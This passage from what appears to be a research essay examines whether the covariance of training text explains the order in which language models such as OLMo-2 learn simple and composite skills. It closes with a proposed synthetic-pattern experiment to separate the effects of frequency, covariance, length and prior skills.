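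A preference for common names is not evidence for covariance order, because a model can learn it from the average frequency of each word alone, as in the unigram stage. Frequency was the best predictor of OLMo-2 32B's answers at its earliest checkpoint for eight of the nine question types that ask for the smaller value, even though the more common name is usually wrong in such questions. A covariance computed from these questions alone would point to the rarer name, so the model was following the statistics of the whole corpus. The preference for one position is also difficult to explain, because Chan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, so position had no covariance with the correct answer in their test questions.

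The theory's prediction is clearer for the correct method. With ten times as many comparisons, gradient descent should learn it ten times sooner. The observed change, from about step 2,500 to somewhere before step 1,000, is consistent with this but too imprecise to confirm it. The theory also predicts that a smaller share of comparisons only delays learning, with no minimum below which learning is impossible, so if a model hasn't learned the method when a training run ends, we can't tell whether it would have learned it later.

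Model size also matters. For the country question, OLMo-2 32B began to use the correct method after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about a trillion, while the 1B and 7B models never did. These models learn from the same kind of text, so a theory based on the covariance of that text can't explain the difference unless it also includes the network's capacity.

### Skills that build on other skills

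The theory has the most difficulty explaining results on composite tasks, which combine simpler ones. Liu and colleagues compared the order in which different language models learn 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite, by testing about 20 checkpoints of each model. In one composite task, the model has to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both forming the "-ing" form and writing in capitals.

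The rank correlation between models averaged 0.81, which shows that the order is stable, but it varied between pairs. OLMo-2 1B agreed more closely with Pythia 1.4B (0.92), which learned from different data, than with OLMo-2 13B (0.72). If the covariance of the training text alone set the order, models from the same family should agree best. Part of the difference between these correlations may come from the scoring, because Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last. Different English corpora also share many statistics, so agreement across corpora does not rule out covariance as a cause.

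In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either component. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both. Checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so a composite and its components could emerge at the same checkpoint, and these ties counted as support for the expected order.

In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, modes grow independently, so learning one skill never depends on learning another first. If a composite task were a separate mode, the network would learn it before its components whenever it was stronger than they were. Theories that recalculate the strengths after each stage, such as the one for diagonal transformers, allow this kind of dependence, but they can't predict the whole order in advance.

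The model might learn the composite tasks later for other reasons. Text that requires both steps is probably rarer than text that requires either one. Errors also compound. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes both only 64% of the time. The composite would then pass an 80% threshold later than its components, even if the model had nothing to learn beyond the two steps.

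Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the accuracy curve of each composite task from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The average error was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they could use all the other tasks, but 0.24 when they could use only simple tasks. This suggests that composite tasks all require something their components don't, perhaps the ability to carry out two steps in sequence. This ability could be a pattern that the model learns at a particular time, but no one has measured its covariance with the next token.

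### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the effects of frequency, covariance, length and earlier skills by adding artificial patterns to ordinary training text. In each of the two patterns below, a cue word makes a target word more likely to come next.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Cue's share of all tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Probability of the target after the cue | 90% | 9% |
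| Target's share of all tokens | 0.1% | 6% |
| Frequency of the cue followed by the target | 0.009% | 0.009% |
| Covariance of cue and target | 0.00009 | 0.00003 |

The covariance is the frequency of the pair minus the product of the frequencies of its two words. If cue frequency determines the learning order, the model should learn pattern B first. If pair frequency determines it, the model should learn both patterns at about the same time. If covariance determines it, the model should learn pattern A first. Both patterns are word pairs, so their length can't explain a difference in when the model learns them.

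A third pattern could test the effect of length separately. In this pattern, two earlier words would predict the target only together, and their combination would have the same covariance with the target as the cue in pattern A. If the model learned this pattern later than pattern A, the delay would measure how long the model takes to build the combined feature.

Researchers could test whether learning one skill depends on others by inventing two simple codes and a composite task that applies one after the other. Every model would train on the same examples of the composite task at the same points in training. Early in training, one group of models would also get examples of the two separate codes, and the other would get equally many examples of unrelated codes. If skills grow independently, both groups should learn the composite task at the same time. If the first group learns it earlier,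 then its learning time depends on what the model has already learned.

Each comparison would need a wide range of strengths and several model sizes. It would also need more than one optimizer, because Adam and Muon should make learning times depend less on strength. Researchers would have to test the hidden states as well as the answers, since the hidden states may encode a pattern before the output matrix can use it. If learning times plotted against covariance followed a single curve for patterns of every frequency and length, the linear theory's rule would extend to language models. If they followed a single curve only among patterns of the same length whose components the model had already learned, covariance would set the order only within each stage.
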